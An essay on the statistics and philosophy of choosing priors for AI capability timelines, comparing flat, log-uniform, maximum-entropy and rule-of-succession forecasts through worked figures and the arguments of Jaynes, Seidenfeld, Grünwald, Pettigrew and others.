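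Jaynes also denied that the principle requires repeated experiments. He held that the maximum-entropy distribution is the most "honest" description of what a person knows, even when no experiment is conceivable. If he is right, the argument for a single event rests on the original appeal to honesty, and concentration shows only that the principle works well for repeated experiments.

### When the cases really are alike

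The appeal to honesty is most persuasive for a finite list of cases with a real symmetry between them. Suppose an inspector will visit a data centre in one of the next 29 weeks and has picked the week by lot. The staff know the procedure but not the result. An employee who put 12.5% on each of the first four weeks would be claiming something that nobody outside the inspector's office could know. A flat prior is clearly correct here, and the entropy argument is hardly needed to show it.

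The 29 years before a capability threshold are not alike in this way, because they come in a fixed order, unlike the faces of a die. The world in year 29 will have had 28 more years of research than the world in year 1, and the threshold can be reached in year 29 only if every earlier attempt has failed. These differences don't show which years are likelier. More research raises the chance of success in a late year, while the chance that the threshold has already been crossed lowers it. A forecaster who can't weigh these effects against each other may still choose a nearly flat prior, but the reason would be a judgement that the effects roughly cancel, not that nothing distinguishes the years.

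### Splitting the cases

In 1986 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that the maximum-entropy answer can change when someone lists the same possibilities in more detail. Maximum entropy gives each of the six faces of a die a probability of 1/6. Seidenfeld split the faces into fourteen cases, which get 1/14 each. Because fourteen isn't a multiple of six, the faces can't all stay at 1/6. A face that covers two of the new cases gets 2/14, and a face that covers three gets 3/14.

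The same calculation with the threshold gives a much larger change. If a forecaster lists only two cases, "within five years" and "later", entropy is highest when each has a probability of one half. With yearly bins, four of the 29 lie within five years, so the probability of "within five years" falls to 13.8%.

| How the forecaster lists the cases | Cases within five years | All cases | Chance within five years |
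|---|---|---|---|
| Within five years, or later | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Within five years, or later and first achieved by a company, a government or a university | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| One-year bins | 4 | 29 | 13.8% |
| One-month bins | 48 | 348 | 13.8% |

This reverses the accusation against the rival, who put half of the probability on the first five years. On the two-case list the rival has the highest possible entropy, 0.69 nats. The flat forecaster has only 0.40, and now appears to be the one claiming unsupported knowledge, that the threshold will probably take more than five years. (The bins on offer can also sway people's own estimates, but the problem here would arise for a reasoner who was immune to that.)

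Defenders reply that people with different information should get different answers. A person who can list 29 bins may know more than a person who can list only two, since the longer list records that "later" covers 25 years and "within five years" only four. Paris's *What You See Is What You Get* (2014) rejects the charges that maximum entropy depends on the language used to state a problem and that it inherits the paradoxes of indifference. Some refinements do not change the answer. Splitting every year into twelve months multiplies the number of cases on both sides of the five-year line by twelve, so the probability stays at 13.8%.

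But the reply doesn't help the forecaster in the example, who knows the bounds of 1 and 30 years under either description. That person already knows that "later" means the 25 years from year 5 to year 30, so writing out the bins adds no information. The forecaster has reached both 50% and 13.8% from the same information, although Jaynes himself required that the same information lead to one prior. The forecaster can insist that only bins of equal length count, but then the 13.8% depends on that requirement.

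Seidenfeld's answer to the defenders is more general. If some refinements carry relevant information and others don't, the reasoner has to judge which are which, and entropy can't make that judgement because it responds only to the number of cases. Dividing "later" by who gets there first cuts the chance of arrival within five years from 50% to 25%, though few people would think that the list of possible winners bears on the date. A forecaster who sees this can hold the probability at 50% and divide only the other half among the three winners. Maximum entropy will then give each of them one sixth, but the 50% has to come from the forecaster. (Seidenfeld also argued that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayes's rule, a separate problem that arises when evidence comes in.)

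## The view that a flat prior is the safest forecast

Someone who concedes that a flat prior assumes equal weighting can still recommend it as a precaution. On this view, the forecaster need not believe that year 3 is as likely as year 27. An even spread limits how badly the forecast can turn out, while any other shape gives some year less probability than the flat prior does and so does worse if that year proves correct.

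### The game between forecaster and nature

If a forecast gave probability p to what happened, its loss under the logarithmic score is −ln p, which grows without limit as p falls towards zero. Entropy is the average of this same quantity. When the forecast is of a date, the probability density at the actual date replaces p. Metaculus bases all its scores on this rule, which is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they really believe. The rule punishes misplaced confidence heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

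With 29 one-year slots, the flat forecast puts 1/29 on each and loses ln 29, or 3.37 nats, whichever year the threshold arrives. Because probabilities sum to one, any other forecast puts less than 1/29 on at least one slot and loses more than 3.37 nats if the threshold arrives there. The flat forecast therefore has the smallest worst-case loss. The same argument works for densities.

Grünwald's *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (2013, first appeared in 2000) proves a more general result that covers forecasters who know more than the bounds. It describes a game in which the forecaster announces a distribution and an opponent, whom statisticians call Nature, picks the true one from all those that fit the forecaster's information. The forecaster's penalty is the expected logarithmic loss.

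If Nature moved first and the forecaster could see its choice, the forecaster would announce the same distribution and have an expected loss equal to its entropy, so Nature would choose the distribution with the highest entropy. The theorem shows that a forecaster who can't see Nature's choice can still guarantee an expected loss no higher than that maximum entropy by announcing the maximum-entropy distribution, and that no other announcement gives as good a guarantee. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, trace this result back at least to Topsøe in 1979 and extend it to other ways of measuring loss.

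For the die with a reported average of 4.5, the maximum-entropy forecast has an expected loss of 1.614 nats under every distribution with that average. A forecaster who announced the loaded die's probabilities instead would have an expected loss of only 1.498 nats if they were right, but 2.303 nats if the die landed only on fours and fives, equally often.

The log-uniform prior is a similar gamble on when the threshold arrives. Its loss is 1.92 nats if the threshold arrives at year 2 and 4.59 if it arrives at year 29. The flat forecast's loss is 3.37 in both cases, and the two break even near year 8.5. Each forecaster expects to come out ahead. The log-uniform forecaster puts a 63% chance on arrival before the break-even year, while the flat forecaster puts a 74% chance on arrival after it.

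The safest forecast isn't always the one with the highest entropy. In one of Grünwald's examples, a forecaster knows that the probability of an event is either 0.1 or 0.95. The 0.1 forecast has the higher entropy, but a forecaster who announces it will lose 2.19 nats on average if the true probability is 0.95. Grünwald prefers announcing 0.5, which loses 0.69 nats in either case. Someone who thinks current AI methods are either nearly good enough or a dead end may be in roughly this position.

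### Betting on the year

Grünwald also presents the game as a lottery. Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket for each of the 29 years. Each ticket costs one unit and pays 29 if the threshold arrives in that year. A flat bettor puts 1/29 of the stake on each ticket and always gets the stake back. The rival who spread half the probability over the first four years would multiply the stake by 3.6 after an early arrival and lose 42% of it after a late one.

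When a bettor plays many rounds and reinvests everything, each round multiplies the bettor's capital, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. Maximising that average is known as Kelly gambling. In a single round, a bettor who wanted the largest expected gain would put everything on the most likely year. AI reaches a given capability threshold only once, so the case for logarithms applies only to someone who makes many such bets and reinvests the winnings.

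The lottery also suggests that the guarantee is worth little, since the flat bettor ends up with the same amount as someone who didn't bet. If the tickets paid 28 units instead of 29, the flat bettor would lose 3.4% every time. Similarly, a flat forecast earns no more on Metaculus's baseline score than not forecasting at all.

The bettor's safety comes from the equal odds, which serve as the base measure. Suppose the bookmaker instead sets odds by doublings, paying 4.9 units on the first year and 100 on the last, with the other years priced to match. The safe strategy is then to divide the stake according to the log-uniform prior. A flat bettor would lose 83% of the stake if the threshold arrived in the first year. Bettors can see the odds before choosing a strategy, but a forecaster who knows only the bounds has no odds to consult, so "equal odds for equal numbers of years" is an extra assumption.

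### How the guarantee depends on the score

A similar reversal happens when the score measures the wait in log years. The log-uniform forecast then loses 1.22 nats at every date. The flat forecast's loss falls from 3.37 nats at year 1 to −0.03 at year 30, so it is no longer the safest.

At any given date, the difference between the two forecasts' logarithmic scores is the same in years and in log years. If the threshold arrives at year 2, the log-uniform forecast beats the flat one by 1.45 nats on either scale. Comparisons between forecasters, such as Metaculus's peer score, which averages the differences between one person's logarithmic score and everyone else's, therefore don't depend on the scale. A forecast's worst-case loss does, because finding it requires comparing the forecast's losses at different dates.

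A different scoring rule can change the answer completely. *Distributional regression with reject option* (2025) describes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which dates from 1976, as widely used. Let F(u) be the forecast probability that the threshold has arrived by year u. The actual outcome is a step that jumps from zero to one at the arrival date y. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the two curves. In the form that *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) uses, with the bounds put in, it is

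CRPS = ∫ F(u)² du from 1 to y, plus ∫ (1 − F(u))² du from y to 30.

The CRPS is measured in years, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain of one date scores the distance between that date and the true one. A near miss therefore scores better than a distant one, whereas the logarithmic score depends only on the density the forecast gave to the true date.

Finding the safest forecast takes a few lines. If the threshold arrives at year 1, the score is the integral of (1 − F)² over the whole interval. If it arrives at year 30, the score is the integral of F². The average of these two scores is

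∫ [¼ + (F(u) − ½)²] du, from 1 to 30.

The squared term can't be negative, so for every forecast this average, and therefore the worse of the two scores, is at least 29/4, or 7.25. Both scores equal 7.25 only if F is one half throughout the interval, which means putting half of the probability at year 1 and half at year 30. The squared gap is then ¼ everywhere, so the score is 7.25 whatever the date.

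The flat forecast scores 2.42 if the threshold arrives in the middle of the interval and 9.67 if it arrives at either end. Its worst-case score is worse than the half-and-half forecast's, but it scores better for any arrival between about year 3.7 and year 27.3, which is 82% of the interval.

| Forecast | Worst log loss, in years | Worst log loss, in log years | Worst CRPS, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
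| Flat | **3.37** (every date) | 3.37 (year 1) | 9.67 (either end) |
| Log-uniform | 4.63 (year 30) | **1.22** (every date) | 17.37 (year 30) |
| Half at each end | Infinite (any date in between) | Infinite (any date in between) | **7.25** (every date) |

Unlike the flat prior, the half-and-half forecast remains the safest under the CRPS on a logarithmic scale or any other scale, because the derivation doesn't use the length of a year. But hardly anyone would believe this forecast, because it gives no chance to the 29 years between the two ends.

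Grünwald and Dawid explain why the answers differ. Every loss function has its own entropy, which is the lowest expected loss achievable by someone who knows the true distribution. This is Shannon's entropy for the logarithmic score and the variance for a single guess graded by its squared error. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) derives the entropy for the CRPS as the integral of G(1 − G), where G is the true cumulative curve. Under broad conditions, the safest action is the best response to the distribution with the highest entropy for the loss being used. The variance and the CRPS entropy are both largest when half of the probability is at each end.

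A defender of the flat prior needs a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, and Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, offers one for a finite list of possibilities. Four conditions on a loss function force it to be logarithmic:

- Full belief in a truth costs nothing.
- The cost rises as belief in the truth falls.
- The loss specific to a proposition depends only on the degree of belief in that proposition.
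- Losses on independent matters add up.

The third condition rules out credit for near misses. This is reasonable for a die, where predicting a five when a six comes up is no better than predicting a one, but it is doubtful for dates. If the threshold arrives in year 11, most people would consider a forecast concentrated on year 10 better than one concentrated on year 25, even if both gave year 11 the same small probability.

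### Good strategies and good guesses

Grünwald called the maximum-entropy distribution "wrong yet useful" and did not conclude that people should believe it. It is a good strategy in one game but may be a poor guess at the truth for other purposes. A forecaster with a flat prior expects to lose 3.37 nats and loses exactly that. The same prior implies a 13.8% chance of arrival within five years, and the theorem does not show that this probability is accurate.

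If a scorer asks only whether the threshold will arrive within five years, the safe answer is 50%, not 13.8%. A forecaster who answers 50% loses 0.69 nats either way, while one who answers 13.8% loses 1.98 nats if the threshold does arrive in that time.

The 13.8% from the yearly list and the 50% from the two-case list contradict each other as beliefs, but they are compatible as strategies, because they are for two different games and a person could sensibly play both. Defending the flat prior as the safest forecast therefore avoids Seidenfeld's objection only by giving up the claim that the prior describes what the forecaster thinks.

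Grünwald advises against using maximum entropy when the result depends on how the problem is described, unless background knowledge picks out a natural list of cases, as the symmetry of a die does. A date forecast based only on the bounds depends on the description and has no such background knowledge.

*Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) develops the idea into a formal theory, in which analysts would state which predictions a distribution is safe for. Grünwald also warns that a forecast can be safe in this sense and still be of little use. A weather forecaster in the Netherlands who gave a 50% chance of rain every day would be roughly calibrated, since it rains there on about half of all days.

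Williamson reaches a related conclusion from the philosophy of evidence. The logarithmic function can be read either as practical loss or as inaccuracy, with the same mathematics, and Williamson prefers the practical reading. If beliefs are reasonable whenever they are compatible with the evidence, then someone with no evidence may hold any distribution, and the pursuit of truth doesn't require a flat one, though a wish to avoid losses can still require it. A forecaster who accepts this may use a flat prior but can't accuse someone with a different prior of going beyond the evidence, because the flat prior goes beyond it too.

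### Pettigrew's argument from accuracy

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends the reading that Williamson rejects. In *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, he argues that people with no evidence who depart from equal probabilities "risk greater inaccuracy than they need to". His argument combines a measure of inaccuracy with a rule called minimax, which requires a person to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Pettigrew proved in 2016 that minimax leads to equal probabilities for a wide class of proper measures, so the argument doesn't depend on choosing the logarithmic one.

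The theorem applies only when the forecaster has a probability for every combination of the possibilities, such as "in year 4 or year 19", and the measure scores them all. The CRPS scores only claims of the form "by year u", so it is not a counterexample. Pettigrew's condition treats the years as interchangeable labels. For a date, treating them as an ordered series, as the CRPS does, seems at least as natural.

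Critics have mostly attacked minimax. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone must choose between a certain £2 and a bet that pays £1,000,000 if the number of stars is odd and £1 if it is even. Minimax requires taking the £2. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) examines how much Pettigrew's conclusion depends on the choice of decision rule.

Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that Pettigrew's principle of indifference makes it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose a forecaster wants to know which of ten similar thresholds AI will cross this decade. There are 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, and the principle gives each the same probability. If AI crosses the first nine thresholds, two combinations remain, one in which it crosses the tenth and one in which it doesn't. They are still equally probable, so the forecast for the tenth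 stays at 50%, although a reasonable person would have become more confident after nine successes in a row.

In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2022) responds to Myrvold by no longer requiring uniform priors, though he still permits them despite their consequences for learning. The book replaces minimax with rules that also give weight to better outcomes, and these rules allow many different priors. The rival's forecast, for example, loses 3.91 nats at worst and 2.08 at best, while the flat one loses 3.37 in every case. The rival's forecast therefore has the lower weighted loss if a forecaster gives the best case a weight of 30% or more and the worst case the rest.

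### Whether to guard against the worst case

The game casts Nature as an opponent who wants the forecaster to fail, but no such opponent chooses when AI will cross a threshold. Grünwald and Dawid assume that Nature takes no account of what the forecaster does, and they caution that minimax methods have problems. Savage (1972) was blunter, and in *Foundations of Statistics* he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics at the time.

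Preparing for the worst still makes sense when, for example, a forecaster faces a bettor who chooses which side of each question to take, or might lose a job after one terrible score. If the score is logarithmic in years, a flat forecast is then a sound choice. But a forecaster who insists on the worst-case guarantee has to ignore any genuine knowledge about the date, even though using it would improve the score on average.

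The forecast with the safest score can lead to a more dangerous decision, because people who act on AI forecasts usually care about losses other than a bad score. Suppose an organisation can spend 1 unit to prepare for arrival within five years, and would lose 5 units if the threshold were reached in that time and it had not prepared. A planner who guards against the worst case prepares, without needing any probabilities. A planner who compares expected losses using a flat prior does not prepare, because the expected loss from being unprepared is 13.8% of 5 units, or 0.69. With the log-uniform prior, that expected loss is 2.4 units, so the planner prepares.

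## The view that an unknown time scale calls for a logarithmic prior

The choice between a flat and a log-uniform prior can determine whether to prepare, so the forecaster needs a reason for it. Maximising entropy doesn't provide one, because it only returns the base measure. In their review *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Kass and Wasserman (1996) call relying on a base measure "rather circular", because choosing one is almost as hard as choosing a prior.

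Jaynes had proposed a solution in 1968. The principle of indifference is applied to outcomes that the forecaster has no reason to tell apart. Jaynes compared whole problems instead. If a problem is restated and the forecaster knows exactly as much about the new version as about the old one, the prior must be the same function in both versions, because people with the same information should assign the same prior. Each such restatement rules out some priors, and enough restatements leave only one. This is called the method of transformation groups, where a group is a set of changes that can be combined and undone.

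### Two observers with different watches

Jaynes considers a process that produces events at random but at a steady average rate, such as radioactive decay. Two observers, Mr X and Mr X′, want to estimate the rate, and neither knows anything about the time scale of the process. Their watches run at different speeds. Mr X's watch advances q seconds for every second on the other, so a rate of λ by Mr X's watch is qλ by the watch of Mr X′.

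Call Mr X's prior density f and the other man's g. The derivation has three steps:

1. Both men are watching the same process, so they must give the same probability to the same range of rates, each in his own units. This requires f(λ) = q g(qλ).
2. Both men are equally ignorant, so they must use the same function, and g = f.
3. Together these give f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every positive q. Setting λ to 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q.

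The prior density must therefore be proportional to 1/λ. With q equal to 10, the equation means that a rate between 1 and 2 is as probable as a rate between 10 and 20. Every doubling of the rate gets the same probability. Any other prior would change form if the person switched watches, and Jaynes took this to mean that the person knew something about the time scale after all.

### From the rate to the wait

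The same argument gives a prior for a waiting time. If two forecasters know nothing about the scale of the wait and measure it in units that differ by a factor of q, they must use the same density f. This requires f(t) = q f(qt) for every q, so f is proportional to 1/t. Between 1 and 30 years, this is the log-uniform prior.

Going through the rate leads to the same place. If the threshold arrives at a constant but unknown rate λ, the density of a wait of t years is λe^(−λt). Weighting each rate by 1/λ and adding up over all rates gives

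∫ λe^(−λt) × (1/λ) dλ = ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = 1/t.

The logarithmic prior also lets the forecaster who worked in years and the one who worked in speed use the same rule without contradicting each other. If the density of the wait t is proportional to 1/t, the density of the speed is proportional to one over the speed.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had recommended the same prior in the 1930s for quantities that must be positive, mainly for a similar reason. A density proportional to 1/σ keeps its form when someone switches from σ to its square or cube. In 1946 Jeffreys added a general rule, which weights each possible value of an unknown by the square root of its Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data would distinguish that value from its neighbours. A given number of observations determines a rate to within the same percentage whether the rate is high or low, so this rule also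 gives 1/λ. Statisticians usually use "Jeffreys's prior" to mean the general rule.

### Dates and durations

A different restatement leads to a flat prior. Suppose two historians want to date an undated letter, and one counts years from the birth of Christ while the other counts from the founding of Rome. Their dates differ by a constant b. If neither calendar gives its user any advantage, the prior must satisfy f(x) = f(x + b) for every b, so its density must be constant. Kass and Wasserman give the same argument for two statisticians, one of whom adds a fixed number to every measurement. The date of the letter is called a location, while the rate in Jaynes's example, or a wait of unknown length, is called a scale.

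The arrival of a capability threshold can be described by its calendar year, which looks like a location parameter, or by the wait until it happens, which looks like a scale parameter. The two numbers differ only by today's date, but treating the arrival as a location gives a 14% chance that it happens within five years, while treating it as a scale gives 47%.

The fact that a waiting time must be positive does not by itself justify a logarithmic prior. Jaynes shows this with a location parameter θ, which can take any real value. For each θ there is exactly one positive number α such that θ = α − 1/α. A flat prior on θ implies a density for α proportional to 1 + 1/α², rather than the logarithmic prior's 1/α, even though α is always positive. A logarithmic prior is right only for a scale parameter, meaning that multiplying the quantity by a positive constant leaves the forecaster with an equivalent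 problem.

Rescaling the waiting time multiplies each date's distance from today and so treats today as a fixed zero point, whereas shifting all dates by the same amount treats none as special. The choice between the logarithmic and flat priors therefore depends on whether today is a meaningful zero point for when the threshold is reached.

### Whether "now" is a natural zero

Today's date seems to be a natural starting point for the forecaster, because the question is how many years from now it will take to reach the threshold. Someone who can't tell whether the answer is 3 or 25 is unsure about its order of magnitude. But today's date has no such importance for the technology. AI research began long before today, and a historian looking back from 2060 would have no reason to measure its progress from December 2026.

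One can keep the logarithmic rule but measure time from an earlier starting point. If the relevant process began c years ago, its total duration is t + c, and a log-uniform prior on that total has a density proportional to 1/(t + c). The bounds on the wait stay at 1 and 30 years.

| Zero point | Total duration at arrival | Chance of arrival within 5 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 to 30 years | 47% | 5.5 years |
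| 2012, when deep learning took off | 15 to 44 years | 22% | 11.7 years |
| 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched the field | 71 to 100 years | 16% | 14.3 years |
| The infinitely distant past | – | 14% | 15.5 years |

The last row is the flat prior. The logarithmic rule approaches it as the zero point moves further into the past, because the difference between 1 and 30 years becomes a small fraction of the total time since that point. Flat and log-uniform priors are the two ends of one family, and a forecaster who places the zero point decades ago should be much nearer the flat end. This argument does not depend on entropy, and it is probably the best one for a flat prior that the method of transformation groups provides.

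In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a related forecasting rule, which predicts how long a thing will last from its present age alone. The rule gives a 95% chance that the thing's future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Applied to the 70 years that AI research has gone without reaching the threshold, it gives a range of 1.8 to 2,730 more years. The probability density t years from now is proportional to 1/(70 + t)². Restricted to the forecaster's bounds, this puts 18% on the first five years.

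The physicist Carlton Caves showed in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that the rule is sound only with Jeffreys's 1/t prior for the total duration, and so only for a person who knows that something is in progress but "cannot identify any time scales", past or future. That condition often fails. An atom has a decay time, a person has a typical lifespan, and a kitchen timer has the 30 minutes it was set for. Caves argues that the rule makes absurd predictions in such cases because it ignores these scales. He concludes in a shorter paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), that the rule is only for phenomena that have no time scale.

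By that standard few AI forecasters qualify for a log-uniform prior, because they know roughly how long it takes to build a data centre, train a model or bring a new chip to market. But these facts may be of little help in predicting when a particular threshold will be reached. A forecaster can know exactly how long one generation of models takes and have no idea whether the threshold is one generation away or ten, and uncertainty about the number of generations is again uncertainty about scale. The logarithmic prior then still has a weaker justification, as a rough description of the beliefs of someone who doesn't know how much work remains.

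### What known bounds do to the symmetry

The forecaster's bounds give information about scale. They allow a wait of 6 years but not a wait of 6 months, so a person who works in years and a person who works in months can't both use the same function of the number of units. The argument about the two watches therefore no longer applies exactly.

Without bounds on the wait, the 1/t prior is improper, meaning that no rescaling will make its probabilities add up to one. It gives equal weight to each of the infinitely many doublings above any given wait and the infinitely many halvings below it, so its total weight is infinite.

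Jaynes had two replies. The first was that complete ignorance of scale is an idealisation, since nobody would regard a problem about atoms as equivalent to one about galaxies, but that the equations must still hold over whatever range expresses the person's ignorance. For the threshold, a wait of 2 to 4 years must be as probable as one of 5 to 10, because both intervals lie within the bounds and differ only in scale. The second reply, which Jaynes considered more constructive, was to use transformation groups to find the base measure, which nobody has to believe as a forecast, and then use maximum entropy to add what the person knows. If the person knows only the bounds, this again gives the log-uniform prior.

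The first reply supports only a limited conclusion. The range from atoms to galaxies covers more than a hundred doublings, while the range from 1 to 30 years covers slightly less than five. The choice of prior matters less when the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is smaller. If the threshold had to arrive between 20 and 30 years from now, the log-uniform prior would put 55% on the first half of the interval and the flat prior 50%. But the choice still matters a great deal for a range of 1 to 30 years, and much of the difference comes from the lower bound.

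The reply supports a flat prior equally well. Shifting the interval of 2–4 years by ten years, to 12–14, also keeps it within the bounds. Someone who regards the arrival as a date can therefore say that shifts within the permitted range leave their ignorance unchanged, and derive a flat prior.

Kass and Wasserman report that Jeffreys's early rules based the prior on the quantity's range, with a constant density for a quantity confined to a bounded interval and 1/σ for one that could be anything above zero. A forecaster who followed these rules would use a logarithmic prior for a wait with no upper limit and switch to a flat one on learning that the wait can't exceed 30 years. That switch is hard to defend, because ruling out waits of more than 30 years gives no reason to think that the wait is as likely to end between years 29 and 30 as between years 1 and 2.

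### Seidenfeld's objection

Conditionalisation means updating by Bayes's rule on an observed event. A person who updates this way starts from one prior, and the order in which independent pieces of evidence arrive does not affect the result. In 1979 Teddy Seidenfeld, who later raised the objection about splitting cases, argued that priors chosen by invariance conflict with conditionalisation. Such a prior depends on the symmetries of a particular description of a problem. Another experiment on the same unknown quantity can have different symmetries and therefore require a different prior, even though the person's ignorance before either experiment was the same.

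Kass and Wasserman give an example of such a conflict, using Jeffreys's general rule and a biased coin whose chance of heads is p. For a fixed number of tosses, the rule gives a prior proportional to p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2). For tossing until a head appears, it gives p^(−1) (1 − p)^(−1/2). Suppose someone tosses the coin four times and gets one head, then tosses until another head appears, which takes three more tosses. The total is two heads and five tails. Updating the first experiment's prior on all seven tosses gives a 31% chance of heads on the next toss. If the two experiments are done in the reverse order, the starting prior is different, and the same seven tosses give a 27% chance.

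Kass and Wasserman mention one reply, that the choice of experiment may itself be informative and so the prior should depend on it. This is plausible if an expert designed the experiment, but much less plausible if the two designs came up in random order.

Jaynes's own method avoids the problem in this case. For an unknown chance of success it gives a prior proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], however long the tossing continues, and the estimate after the seven tosses is 2/7, or 29%, in either order. But the method has a similar problem in an example from Kass and Wasserman, where measurements follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, with an unknown centre μ and an unknown width σ. If x has a Cauchy distribution, so does 1/x. Jaynes's argument about location and scale gives a prior proportional to 1/σ when applied to x. When applied to 1/x and converted back to μ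 and σ, it gives one proportional to 1/[σ(μ² + σ²)]. Somebody has to decide whether x or 1/x is the natural way to record the measurement, which is the kind of choice the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

For the threshold, the passing of time is enough to produce a conflict between two forecasters who each start by professing ignorance of the time scale. Suppose the first adopts the log-uniform prior today, and after five years the threshold hasn't arrived. The second then adopts a log-uniform prior over the remaining wait, which both know is between 1 and 25 years. This gives a 50% chance of arrival within the next five years. The first forecaster, who has conditionalised, now has a density proportional to 1/(5 + s) for a remaining wait of s years, and puts the chance at 32%.

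The original forecaster could reply that five years without success are evidence about the scale, so anyone who knows about them shouldn't start afresh. This is reasonable, but it applies equally to the original forecast, which began after decades of AI research had failed to reach the threshold. A flat prior avoids this particular conflict because what remains of it after five years is still flat.

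### Priors as conventions

A person can accept all of this and still use such priors by giving up the claim that they represent ignorance. Jeffreys moved in this direction when he came to think that if several methods turned out equally good, "a decision can be made by international agreement", as with units of measurement. Kass and Wasserman observe that most of the field followed, and they compare these priors to the default settings in a computer package. The philosopher John Norton argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* that probabilities can't express ignorance about every alternative in a full set, because they must add up to one. He thinks any prior deserves at most to be called a "partial ignorance prior".

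A conventional prior does little harm when data are plentiful, because different priors soon lead to nearly the same conclusion. Kass and Wasserman warn against trusting any default prior when data are scarce. If nobody has crossed a threshold, there are no arrival dates to learn from, so the conventional prior would determine most of the forecast. Agreeing on a log-uniform prior would make forecasts comparable, but it wouldn't make a 47% chance within five years any more credible.

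### What Jaynes concluded about bounded quantities

Jaynes's work on an unknown chance of success, p, shows most directly that he did not think bounds alone justify a flat prior. The chance must lie between 0 and 1, so it is bounded, as the forecaster's wait is. Bayes and Laplace gave it a flat prior. Jaynes instead imagined a large population whose members hold different opinions about the chance because they have read conflicting reports. They all then receive the same new evidence and update by Bayes's rule. Jaynes reasoned that if the population is in total confusion, individual opinions may change but their overall distribution should not. The only density with this property is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], which is concentrated near 0 and 1.

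He thought this matched how scientists reason. A chemist who finds an unlabelled jar and sees one small sample of its contents dissolve in water concludes that the rest will dissolve too. A flat prior gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample will dissolve. Jaynes reinterpreted the flat prior as the state of knowledge of someone who has already seen one success and one failure, and so knows that both are possible. On his account, a prior that is flat over a bounded interval can therefore reflect definite information.

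Other advocates of formal priors are also wary of flat ones. José Bernardo, in *Reference Analysis*, warns that the naive use of simple flat priors often "hides important unwarranted assumptions" that can dominate an analysis. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, recommends confidence in formal methods and more caution about casual ones, and choosing a flat prior merely because an interval has two ends seems clearly casual. Jaynes never considered the general problem solved. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups*, a chapter of his posthumous textbook, he calls translating information into priors the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

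Jaynes, who founded the maximum-entropy principle, derived flat priors for locations from the premise that a shift leaves the problem unchanged, not from bounds alone. A forecaster who cites him in support of a flat prior on the wait has to defend that premise and explain why thresholds 2 and 12 years away differ only by a shift, as two historical dates do.

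## The view that the prior belongs on the process behind the date

The date on which AI crosses a threshold depends on how hard the problem is, how many people work on it and what machines they have. A forecaster can assume ignorance about that process instead of about the date, and then calculate the distribution over dates. The forecaster then doesn't have to decide whether the arrival date is a location or a scale parameter. This approach also takes into account that researchers have already tried for decades without success, which the bounds of 1 and 30 years leave out.

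### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and gave p a flat prior between 0 and 1. For AI, each year since the field began in 1956 can count as a trial, and every trial so far has failed.

If the yearly chance is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Updating the flat prior on those failures gives p a density of (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next m years also fail is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over this density:

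∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), with the integral running from 0 to 1.

Subtracting this from one gives the chance of at least one success in the next m years, m/(n + m + 1). After 70 failures, the chance of success within ten years is 10/81, or 12.3%.

The same formula gives a 6.6% chance of reaching the threshold within five years and a 30% chance within 30. The median wait is 71 years, but the chance of waiting more than a thousand years is also 6.6%, and the average wait is infinite. This heavy tail comes from very small values of p, which 70 failures do little to rule out.

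This curve is almost the same as the one from Gott's rule. Within the forecaster's bounds, it makes the first year about twice as likely as the last. That is fairly close to flat, but the upper bound has removed the 70% of the original probability that lay beyond year 30.

No prior on a constant yearly chance of success, p, can produce a flat distribution over dates. Each extra year before the first success requires one more failure, which multiplies the probability by 1 − p. Later years are therefore less likely than earlier ones whatever the forecaster believes about p, unless p is certain to be 0 or 1. A flat prior on the date requires a rising hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in a year given no arrival before it, so a forecaster can't be indifferent about the date and also think that every year offers the same chance of success.

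### Why Davidson rejected the rule

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving on AGI timelines begins with Laplace's rule. Davidson counted 64 failures by the end of 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

He then rejected the calculation because of what it implies for 1956. Before any failures, the formula gives m/(m + 1), so someone at the Dartmouth workshop should have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. A forecaster who starts out this optimistic will still be too optimistic after updating on the failures.

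Davidson's other complaint was that the early forecasts depend on how long a trial lasts. The chance of success in the first ten years is 91% with yearly trials, 99% with monthly trials and 50% with decade-long trials. Indifference about a yearly chance is a different assumption from indifference about a monthly chance, so the forecaster still has to choose a scale. After seventy years of failure, trial length makes little difference to the forecast for the next ten years, which is 11.1% with decade-long trials and 12.5% with monthly ones, but all of these versions still share the initial optimism.

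### Jaynes's prior when nothing has succeeded

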